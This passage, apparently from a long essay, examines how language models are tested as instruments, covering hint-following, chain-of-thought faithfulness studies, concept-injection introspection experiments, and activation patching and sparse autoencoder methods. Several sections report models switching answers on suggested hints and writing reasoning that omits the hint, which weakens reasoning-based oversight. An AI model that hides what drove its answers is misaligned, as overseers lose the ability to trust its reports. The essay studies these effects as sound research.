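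Other changes do more harm than rewording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typing errors, extra spaces and stray quotation marks to six multiple-choice tests. The most damaging change to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Both models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The most damaging paraphrase lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points and those of the six open models by at most 1.2, although GPT-5's fell by 5.7. These figures exaggerate the typical effect because they describe the worst variant of each kind. But scoring is unlikely to explain all of the damage from messy text, since most models coped well with paraphrase under the same scoring. Hua and colleagues seem to be right about rewording, at least on average, but models have real trouble with messy text.

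Using a language model as the judge also replaces one instrument with another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when researchers reworded the instructions, one judge kept the same preference on only 8 of 10 questions and a second judge on 7. That sample is tiny, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than comparing an answer with a known correct one. Still, *JudgeSense* (2026) is right that people need to measure the judge's own sensitivity to wording. Hua and colleagues checked their judge against a second judge and human markers. The human check matters because two models may share errors.

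### Advice from a professor, a friend and a dog

Adding a hint has a more regular effect. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions and added a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." In other versions the hint came from "my friend" or "my dog". For each model they chose 800 pairs of a question and a suggested answer, and ran each version 200 or 500 times to measure how often the model chose each option.

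On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by roughly the same factor whether the model had initially favoured that answer or not. Suppose the factor is 2.7. An answer that the model chose 20 per cent of the time has odds of 0.25, which rise to about 0.68, a probability of 40 per cent. An answer it chose half the time rises to 73 per cent. The other options shrink but keep their proportions to one another. In logarithms, the shift for question q, suggested answer i and source s is approximately

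Δ = αₛ + η(q, i),

where αₛ is the strength of the source and η is how easily a hint can move the model towards that answer on that question. The professor was the strongest source, while the friend and the dog were nearly the same.

The formula also made successful predictions. Guo and colleagues used it to predict a model's responses to one source from its responses to the other two. Their error was between a quarter and just over a third of the error they got when they ignored the differences between questions.

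Further experiments tested whether two models took account of a source's reliability. On a question with four options, a predictor that is right 25 per cent of the time provides no information, and one that is never right rules out the answer it suggests. Yet hints from both kinds of predictor made the models more likely to choose the suggested answer. Telling a model that the answer was *not* (B) made it less likely to choose (B). The experiments suggest that naming an option matters a great deal and that the source's stated reliability matters much less than it should. When one model wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition," it may therefore not have had a strange belief about dogs.

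Guo and colleagues can predict what these models will do, but they don't know how the models do it or what produces the effect. They suspect it comes from training that rewarded models for following hints, but they couldn't test this because they didn't have earlier versions of the models. They showed only that such training produces a similar pattern in a small artificial model.

### Does the written reasoning mention the hint?

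Researchers also use hints to investigate the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This reasoning seems to show how the model reached its answer, so they test whether it leaves out things that affected the answer. They record the model's answer to a question, then add a hint pointing to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

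Young ran the test on 12 models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and got 10,276 switched answers. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Models mentioned the hint least often, 35.5 per cent of the time, when it was a claim that they had chosen the hinted option in an earlier conversation.

The rates depend heavily on how the reasoning texts are judged. Young's main judge, a language model, classified 69.7 per cent of them as acknowledging the hint. A second method, which searched for keywords and passed doubtful cases to three other models, classified 82.6 per cent that way. For hints attributed to a professor, the two figures were 53.9 and 97.3 per cent. The main judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint, while the keyword search counted any phrase that suggested acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent with the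 main judge, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, because any added text can change an answer. If it did so 14 per cent of the time, as in the medical questions, and a third of those changes landed on the suggested option, that would account for nearly 5 per cent of all runs. The models in Young's test switched to the suggested option in 20 to 45 per cent of runs, so between a tenth and a quarter of the switches might be accidental. In those runs, reasoning that didn't mention the hint would have left nothing out. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length would have been a useful control.

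In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal numbers, to detect when a hint had affected the model. When the probe detected an influence, two small models acknowledged the hint in only 23.1 and 28.6 per cent of cases. The check isn't fully independent, because the probe was trained on examples labelled by comparing prompts with and without the hint. But it suggests that the low rates aren't just a result of how people select the switched answers.

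Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning which omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. A short text can't list everything that affected a calculation spread over many layers. When they took 16 samples of a model's reasoning on each question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90 per cent in one model but stayed below half in two others. Taking more samples hardly helped when the hint was hidden in formatting.

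Zaman and Srivastava also replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers whose reasoning had not mentioned the hint. The written reasoning was therefore helping to produce those answers, and further tests showed that a hint can act through reasoning that never mentions it. They are right that omission alone doesn't show that the reasoning is made up afterwards. But when a chain of thought omits the hint, someone who relies on it alone to learn why the model gave its answer still misses an important influence.

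### Taking the slide away

When the model is the instrument, the simplest test is to remove the specimen. If a microscope shows the same dots with no slide on the stage, the microscope is making them. Asadi and colleagues ran this test on models that accept images as well as text. They asked questions about pictures without supplying them, and on average the models confidently described nonexistent details more than 60 per cent of the time.

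One of their tests contains 1,042 questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 got about 641 right (61.5 per cent) with the images and 456 right without them. A laboratory that judged the model by the first figure would have greatly overestimated how much it learned from the images. GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. This more obvious control would therefore have partly hidden the problem.

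The experiment shows that a model can often answer without the image, but not that it ignores an image when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that it does. To test that, a researcher could show the model a micrograph of a platelet with five dense bodies, then one with three, and ask how many there are each time. This is the nearest counterpart to microinjection, because the researcher knows what they have changed and what the new answer should be. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a related test with blank and mismatched images, where the model should refuse to answer. Before extra training, models treated the useless image as evidence in 45 to 88 per cent of cases, and afterwards in 3 to 18 per cent. Because the researchers knew the correct response to these images, they could tell that the training had worked.

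Such a test isn't possible when a model answers a question about the world from memory. If a country moved its capital tomorrow, the model would keep naming the old one until someone retrained it or put the news in the prompt. In this case the model is more like an old photograph than a microscope, because changing the specimen doesn't change the picture.

### What a changed answer entitles us to believe

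A prompting experiment meets the standard set by microinjection if the researcher knows which fact they changed, has good reason to expect a particular result, and shows that harmless changes don't have the same effect. Yang and colleagues' question about the patient's gender easily meets this standard, but the finding that 14.9 per cent of diagnoses changed does not. Guo and colleagues' hints also meet it, because they moved answers in a predictable direction and the effect reversed when the wording denied the option. In the tests of written reasoning, the hint is a proper intervention, but whether the text acknowledges it is a matter of interpretation, as the two scores for the professor show.

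A successful experiment justifies the belief that this model's answers depend on this fact in prompts like these. Van Fraassen could believe that too, because anyone can read the prompts and outputs. Researchers who use hints to study written reasoning are doing something like what physicists did when they used electrons to study the weak force, except that the researchers' tools are sentences, whose existence nobody doubted.

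A language model computes its answer by passing the prompt through its layers, so if changing a fact in the prompt changes the answer, something in the layers must carry the difference. This follows from how engineers built the model, and it is true of every change to a prompt that changes the answer. It doesn't tell us which part of the model carries the difference or in what form. To find that out, researchers have to change something inside the model.

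## Ablating and altering the inside of a language model

In a language model's layers, components called attention heads copy information from one token's list of numbers to another's, while groups of artificial neurons process each token's information separately. Researchers can record all these numbers while the model runs, and can overwrite any of them and let the calculation continue.

Recording alone has the weakness that Hacking saw in looking through a microscope without touching the specimen. A probe may read a fact from the model's internal numbers, such as whether a noun is plural, even if the model never uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder could work out the word from the ripples, but that doesn't mean the pond represents the word. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change it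 and see whether the output changes.

Woodward's account of causation suits this work well because it defines a cause by what changes when someone intervenes on it and holds everything else fixed. A regular connection between two things isn't enough to make one the cause of the other. Causation also runs in one direction, so changing an effect doesn't change its cause. Biologists can rarely hold everything else in a cell fixed, but people who study language models can, because they can store the model's other internal values and put them back.

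Millière and Buckner set a stricter test for whether a pattern of numbers represents something. The pattern must carry information about the thing and affect the model's behaviour in a relevant way, and the model must be able to misrepresent the thing.

### Overwriting the numbers

Suppose that an internal value averages 5 over many prompts and is 6 on the prompt that researchers are studying. They could change it in several ways:

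| Method | What the researchers put in | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The average over many prompts | 5 |
| Resample ablation | The value from another prompt, picked at random | 4.3, say |
| Activation patching | The value from a prompt chosen to differ in one respect | 2, say |
| Steering | The old value plus a chosen amount | 6 + 3 = 9 |

Zero ablation removes both the part's usual level of 5 and whatever was special about this prompt, and later layers may rely on that usual level. Mean ablation removes only what was special about the prompt. Resample ablation gives later layers misleading information instead of none, but it always uses a value that the part really takes.

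Researchers usually change many values at once. In steering, they add a list of numbers **v**, multiplied by a strength α, to the list **h** that the model has computed:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**.

They often obtain **v** by recording the model's internal values on text about some concept and subtracting its values on other text.

Millière and Buckner explain activation patching with an example about capital cities. Researchers run a model on "The capital of France is", which it should complete with "Paris", and store its internal values. Then they run it on "The capital of Germany is" and replace one component's values with the stored ones. If the output changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", that component carries information that helps determine the answer.

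A score expresses how much of the difference the patch restores. Researchers often measure the output as the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Berlin". If this is 4 in the French ("clean") run, −1 in the German ("corrupted") run and 3 after the patch, then

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 0.8.

The patch has restored 80 per cent of the difference, but this figure isn't a probability. A raw difference of 3 makes "Paris" about 20 times as likely as "Berlin", compared with about 55 times in the clean run. The scores of different components also needn't add up to 1, because two components on the same route may each score 0.8.

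Researchers learn less from ablating single neurons than they once hoped, because most neurons help represent several unrelated things and most concepts are spread over many neurons. Removing one neuron therefore damages many things slightly. Editing a pattern spread across many neurons is often more informative. Millière and Buckner describe work in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to find the values associated with singular and plural subjects. Adjusting those values made the model better at choosing the right verb, which random damage would be unlikely to do.

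### From Texas to California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company had released in October 2024. When they gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it put the probability of "Austin" at 98 per cent. The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

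The team first trained a second program to imitate the model's neurons with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognise. The researchers read the texts that activated each feature, labelled it, and combined related features into groups such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". They then drew a diagram of how the groups seemed to affect one another. The diagram contained a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct route from Dallas to "say Austin".

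The diagram describes the imitation, so the team tested it by intervening on the original model. When they set the "Dallas" features to a negative multiple of their normal value, the model named other state capitals, with Albany at 34 per cent and Sacramento at 33 per cent. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

They then ran the model on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Returning to the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. If the model really used an intermediate step, it should now name the capital of California. It did, and swaps with four other places worked too:

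| Place swapped in for Texas | Strength of the new features | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

California is the weakest case. Sacramento had already received a third of the probability when the team only suppressed Dallas, so it may be a default answer. Constantinople is much less likely to be one. If the swaps had merely disrupted the model, we would not expect it to produce the right city five times.

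The swaps also partly meet Millière and Buckner's stricter test. With the California features switched on, the model had the wrong state for Dallas and gave exactly the wrong answer that this mistake would produce.

As in microinjection, Lindsey and colleagues chose a particular target, knew what should happen if they were right about it, and could repeat the procedure. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any intervention's effects, so they couldn't relabel the features to suit the results.

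In one case from the same study, the place of the intervention matters, as it does with a needle. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model end the line with "habit" instead. Steering at other tokens had no such effect.

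Some of the team's checks could not have failed, because the team holds the altered features at their new values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects on features before that layer will agree with the diagram. The team acknowledges this and relies mainly on the model's outputs, where agreement isn't guaranteed. They also say their diagrams gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose the published cases from the successes. The experiment shows that the model used an intermediate step for this sentence, but not how often it reasons this way.

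### Injecting a thought and asking about it

Researchers can also use steering to test what a model reports about its internal state. They usually have nothing to compare such a report with, but if they have added something to that state themselves, they can check the report against what they added.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations on the same request about other words. He did this for 50 words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added one of the resulting differences to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have inferred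 the injection from its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercial models falsely reported one. That result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, which is still far below the 20 per cent success rate. The success rate may be slightly inflated because it comes from the best of many settings.

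To check whether injecting a concept simply makes a model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey injected the same lists while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Lists of random numbers had to be much larger before the model detected any of them, and even then it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

In another experiment, he forced the model to answer with an out-of-place word such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he injected the concept of bread before the forced answer, the model more often said it had meant the word. Injecting the concept after the answer had no similar effect. So the model's report depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text of the conversation.

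In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models, whose internal values anyone can inspect. They used 821 concepts and counted only coherent answers. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of trials and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither reported one in the control trials, although there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9 per cent of the time for Qwen and 12.9 per cent for Llama.

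Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8 per cent) were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can notice that something is unusual without being able to tell what it is. A metallurgist is in much the same position when they see a dark line in a foil but don't know which sheets of atoms are diffracting.

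Their controls also make the detection results less impressive. At many layers, an injected model was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had. At one of the better layers and strengths, Qwen said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the rate for the real question at that setting, so a tendency to say yes explains some of the raw score but not all of it.

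False alarms matter even more in base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that a base version of the model Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40 per cent of trials with an injection and 42.3 per cent of trials without one, so it couldn't tell them apart. The assistant version detected 10.8 per cent of injections at a moderate strength and gave no false alarms. When the team removed a direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent. They suspect that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts.

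Two studies address the problem that injecting a concept can make a model more likely to say yes, whether or not it detects the injection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tests small models on questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, using the same injection settings as for the detection questions. Stronger injections made these models more likely to say yes but no better at detecting anything. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoid yes-or-no questions. They show a model ten labelled tokens, inject a concept at one of them or at none, and ask which token they changed.

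Averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, three models named the right token out of ten in 44 to 66 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A general tendency to say yes can't explain that. However, the figures are for concepts that had done well in earlier trials, and Llama was poor at recognising when nothing had been injected. With shuffled digits as labels, it named a token in about 87 per cent of the runs without an injection.

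Some critics think this is only anomaly detection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarises an argument by Singh and colleagues that models can't reliably tell a change to their internal state from a change to their input. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is a kind of introspection if the report depends on the change and doesn't merely translate it into words. Part of this dispute is about the word "introspection". Whether self-reports track the states a researcher cares about matters more to a researcher who wants to use them as an instrument.

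*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a state associated with pain into a language model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it in the internal values where the model forms its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, however, its answers mentioned the state no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. A model's failure to mention a state is therefore poor evidence that the state is absent.

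### When other parts make up the loss

Ablation can understate a component's importance because later components may compensate for its removal. Suppose a component adds 2 to the raw score of the right answer. When researchers remove it, later components receive different input and add back 1.4, so the score falls by only 0.6. Removing a component that adds 1 and has no backup would lower the score by 1, making that component seem more important than the first. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated, which they called the Hydra effect.

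In this example, researchers could recover the full 2 by freezing every later component at its original value before removing the first one, as Woodward's definition of a direct cause requires. But 0.6 is also a correct measurement of what the model loses when the component is removed without freezing the others. That number is useful to an engineer deciding whether the model could do without the component, while a researcher studying what the component normally contributes needs the 2.

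In the Dallas experiment, suppressing the features for the word "state" left Austin at 91 per cent. Those features may contribute little, or the shortcut from Dallas to Austin may have made up the difference. We can't determine which from the output alone.

Researchers can often find hidden backups by intervening in both directions. They corrupt a component in a clean run and see how much the output loses, then restore it in a corrupted run and see how much the output recovers. Suppose two components, A and B, together produce an output of 1:

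| How A and B combine | Loss when researchers corrupt only A | Recovery when they restore only A |
|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary (AND) | 1 | 0 |
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 1 |
| Each adds half (ADDER) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ablation alone would make A look useless in the OR case, and restoration alone would make it look useless in the AND case. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proposes combining the two interventions to tell the cases apart, and reports that this takes little more computation than existing methods.

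Zou and colleagues found 32 attention heads, which they call gate heads, that affect whether a model reports an injection, and one or two later heads, which they call router heads, that help select which token it names. When they reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model stopped naming a token. Supplying the router heads' values from a run with an injection did not fully reverse this. The two groups work roughly like a logical AND, in which both are needed, so researchers who had only tried restoring the router heads would have underestimated their role.

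### States the model never enters

An intervention can also have an effect because it puts the model into a state that no prompt would produce. Suppose two internal values are (1, 0) when a text is in English and (0, 1) when it is in French. Mean ablation replaces each value with its average, which gives (0.5, 0.5), a combination that never normally occurs. The model's behavior may then be a response to that combination, and we may learn little from it about how the model handles languages. The bacteriologists who saw mesosomes had a similar problem, because the fixative had created the structures they were studying.

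*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measures how common it is for interventions to produce internal states unlike those that models reach on their own. It compares the two sets of states using the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the least average distance that points in one set would have to move to match the other. If natural values are 1, 2 and 3 and intervened values are 3, 4 and 5, the distance is 2. Two samples of natural states also differ a little by chance, so the study uses the distance between such samples as a baseline.

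Three common kinds of intervention exceeded the baseline. The first adds an average difference between two conditions, much as steering does. The second edits the features found by a program like the one that imitated Claude's neurons. The third searches for a direction inside the model that corresponds to some variable. All three can move a model away from its natural states, even when it then behaves as researchers predicted.

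A shift of this kind is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. Researchers can reduce the risk by using values from real runs, keeping interventions weak, and reporting how far the altered states lie from natural ones. Lindsey and colleagues had to multiply features by eight to swap Texas for British Columbia, China or the Byzantine Empire, none of which is a US state. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism the sentence had activated. The swaps with California and Georgia needed only a factor of two, so they are better evidence of what the model normally does, even though the Byzantine Empire swap produced a more surprising answer, Constantinople.

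Concept injection deliberately puts a model in an unnatural state to test whether the model can detect it. This limits what we can conclude from a success, because a model that detects a foreign pattern in its internal values may still be unable to report the ordinary states that produce its answers.

### A route that is normally idle

In 2023 Makelov and colleagues described a subtler way that patching can mislead. Researchers often patch only one direction within a component, and the patch can then have exactly the predicted effect through a route that the model never uses.

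For example, a tiny network receives a number *x* and computes three internal values, *a* = *x*, *b* = 0 and *c* = *x*. Its output is 2*b* + *c*. The value *a* has no effect on the output, and because *b* is always zero, the output equals *c*.

Run the network with *x* = 1, and it outputs 1. Run it with *x* = 3, and it outputs 3. Now suppose a researcher thinks that the sum *a* + *b* carries the input. They return to the first run and change this sum from 1 to 3, its value in the second run, while keeping the difference *a* − *b* at 1. The only way to do both is to set *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The output becomes

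2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

The patching score is (3 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 1, a perfect score. The researcher would conclude that the network uses *a* + *b*, but it actually uses *c*. The patch worked because the sum varies with *a*, which has no effect, and patching the sum also changed *b*, which normally stays at zero.

Copying both *a* and *b* from the second run reveals the mistake. They become 3 and 0, and the output stays at 1. Checking for unnatural states would also reveal it, since *b* is never 1 in an ordinary run. A researcher who patches a direction should therefore also patch the whole component and check whether the effect remains.

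Wu and colleagues, who had helped develop a method for finding such directions, replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even explanations that most people would accept can satisfy it. They attributed the cases found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method. Their objection is reasonable when information is spread over many values, because later layers will often ignore some of it. But it doesn't support the researcher's conclusion in this example, since neither *a* nor *b* contributes anything in a normal run.

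The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect on the output, because the search will pick an idle route if that route has the largest effect. The state-capital experiment is less exposed to this risk because the program that supplied its features was trained to imitate the model's neurons in general, not to change the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento.

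### Parts that a method defines

A biologist can see a glass needle before it goes near a cell, and can recognise a cell without the needle. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, knew the features in their "Texas" group only through the program that had learned them, and they assembled the group by hand. They included one feature that responds to law and government in Texas because, in a sentence about Dallas, its main role seemed to be representing the state. They admit that cells are well defined, whereas the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

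Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, discuss a symptom of this called feature splitting. Depending on the settings they choose, researchers find more, finer features or fewer, coarser ones, and they have no principled way to decide which set is right. Williams and colleagues think this is a problem only for those who expect a model to have a single true set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the real parts of nature. On this view, researchers should judge a way of dividing a model by how well it helps them explain, predict and control what the model does.

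A model can have mechanisms at several levels, much as a body has organs and cells. Biologists can usually recognise both by several methods, and can explain how cells make up organs. But when two settings of one program give different features, researchers may not know whether they have found two levels or one real pattern and an artifact.

Those who trust interventions on models can answer that no biologist has had such control. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, say that researchers can study neural networks rigorously, unlike the human brain, because they can intervene causally on the networks. They can set any internal value exactly, store all the others, and run the same prompt again. A biologist who bursts a cell must start again with another, which is never quite the same. Researchers can also try thousands of controls, such as altering random components of the same size.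 Zou and colleagues ran such a control and found that altering random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had less effect than altering their gate heads.

This control removes many of the doubts that trouble microscopists. Researchers know that the change reached the intended values and that this copy of the model is the same as the last. But they can set a value to exactly 7.31 without knowing whether it represents Texas, American states or nothing that has a name.

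Some parts do exist independently of any interpretability method. The model's engineers chose how many layers and attention heads it has, and anyone can find them in its code. Zou and colleagues worked with heads partly for this reason, since features learned by a separate program may not match the model's own calculation. But the group of 32 gate heads is again a product of the method. The researchers searched for the combination that most changed the model's reports, and they searched separately for heads that switch reports on and heads that switch them off.

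Like a dislocation, a feature can be real without being a separate object. It may be a pattern in a model's numbers that plays the same role across prompts. The swaps give good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku contains some pattern that represents the state and affects the answer. They give weaker evidence that "Texas" is the right name for this pattern or that it forms a single part, because dividing the same numbers differently might also have led to Sacramento.

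## Agreement between methods, and tests on language models of known structure

The "Texas" features that Lindsey and colleagues altered might partly be artifacts of the program that found them. Researchers check interpretability methods in two of the ways that microscopists check instruments. They compare results from different methods, and they test methods on models built to a known design.

### Two autoencoders, one model

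The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal values as a few active features. Its encoder turns a list of, say, 768 numbers into a list of 32,768, nearly all of them zero. Each of the 32,768 positions is a feature with its own direction in the space of the model's internal values. The decoder rebuilds the original list by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by how active it is. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the rebuilt list is close to the original. Researchers then label the features based on the texts that activate them, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

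An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, and if the features it finds belong to the model, the choice of those numbers shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two autoencoders on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random start. They then paired each feature with a counterpart in the other autoencoder, choosing the pairs that were most similar overall. Similarity was the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A feature counted as shared if the encoder and decoder both gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

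Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. With about 131,000 features and a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared.

Chance can't explain the matches. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.7 is as unlikely as a chance match between platelets. But the two autoencoders have the same design and were trained on the same text, so they are more like two slices from one preparation than like Skaer's two microscopes. If the design or the text tends to produce a certain feature, both autoencoders will have it.

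A feature that appears in only one autoencoder isn't necessarily an artifact. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity well. Its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. The model may well process those citations distinctively, and the other autoencoder may have used its limited number of features for something else. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

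Overlap also depends on how the autoencoder is built and trained. Longer training increased it, and more features reduced it. An older design, which penalises activity instead of keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, gave more consistent results, and earlier researchers who used it with fewer features had reported that over 90 per cent were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up a model's values in a useful way but does not list the features the model really uses, a view that a constructive empiricist would accept.

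### Features in a model that has learned nothing

A biologist can test whether a stain creates dots by applying it to a specimen that has none. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models. They replaced the learned weights of several Pythia models with random numbers, which left the models unable to predict text, and trained sparse autoencoders on these randomised models. They then had a language model describe what activated each of a sample of features, and tested whether it could use the description to recognise where the feature was active.

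In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where every token got a new list of random numbers each time it appeared.

That control suggests that the features came from regularities in the text. A random network still starts with the same list of numbers each time it receives the same token, so those regularities persist inside it. An autoencoder can then find a feature for, say, percentage signs in a network that has learned nothing about percentages. The random network does respond to percentage signs in a particular way, so the feature isn't strictly an artifact of the autoencoder. But a researcher who found such a feature in a trained model could easily mistake it for something the model had learned.

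Trained models did differ from random ones in a way the usual score didn't measure. Their features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if those features stood for more abstract things, while features in random models stayed tied to one token or a few. In the smallest models, though, the score separated trained from random fairly well.

Autoencoders aren't the only method with this problem. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several methods, including some causal analyses, can give plausible explanations of random networks. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for chance matches, and it found some whose activity seemed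 to predict the emotions in the photographs.

The experiment that changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento is much less open to this doubt. A random network contains no information about state capitals, so no change to its internal values could reliably make it output the right one. An intervention with a specific, correct result is better evidence of learning than a good description of what activates a feature.

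### Rival mechanisms

Even when researchers agree on which parts of a network matter, they may disagree about what those parts do. Suppose a tiny network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, *x* and *y*, is 1. The network computes *a* = *x* + *y* and *c* = 2 − *x* − *y*, and outputs the smaller of the two.

| Inputs | *a* | *c* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
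| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Two researchers can explain the network differently and both fit every row of the table. One reads any *a* above zero as "at least one input is 1" and any *c* above zero as "not both are 1", and says the network checks that both statements are true. The other reads *a* = 2 as "both are 1" and *c* = 2 as "neither is 1", and says the network checks that both statements are false.

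Activation patching can settle this case. The test runs the network with both inputs at 0, then replaces *a* with 1, its value from another run. The colleague's account predicts that the output will stay at 0, because *c* still means "neither is 1". The researcher's account predicts 1, and the network outputs 1, the smaller of 1 and 2.

But patching doesn't always single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, meaning any part of it that might compute XOR alone. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, giving more than 45,000 explanations of one simple computation.

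They also worked in the other direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where swapping values between runs had exactly the effects each algorithm predicted. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

The counts overstate the problem. Two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra connection, and the same algorithm counts as two explanations if it fits two different sets of neurons. A network with redundant parts will produce many such pairs. The result for the two algorithms is more serious, because they are different accounts of what the network does and both passed a test that researchers regard as strict.

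Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but they saw no clear further reduction after four tasks. Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so we can't predict from these experiments how many explanations would pass the same tests on a language model.

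One response is to ask only that an explanation let people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues cite van Fraassen among the philosophers who take a pragmatic view of explanation. An engineer who wants a different output can use either algorithm if the intervention works. But two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree on the next, so this standard is not enough for someone who wants to know how the model will behave in new conditions. A stricter test would require an explanation to account for both the parts it includes and the parts it leaves out. This would also help with the idle routes that can mislead activation patching.

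### The return to single neurons

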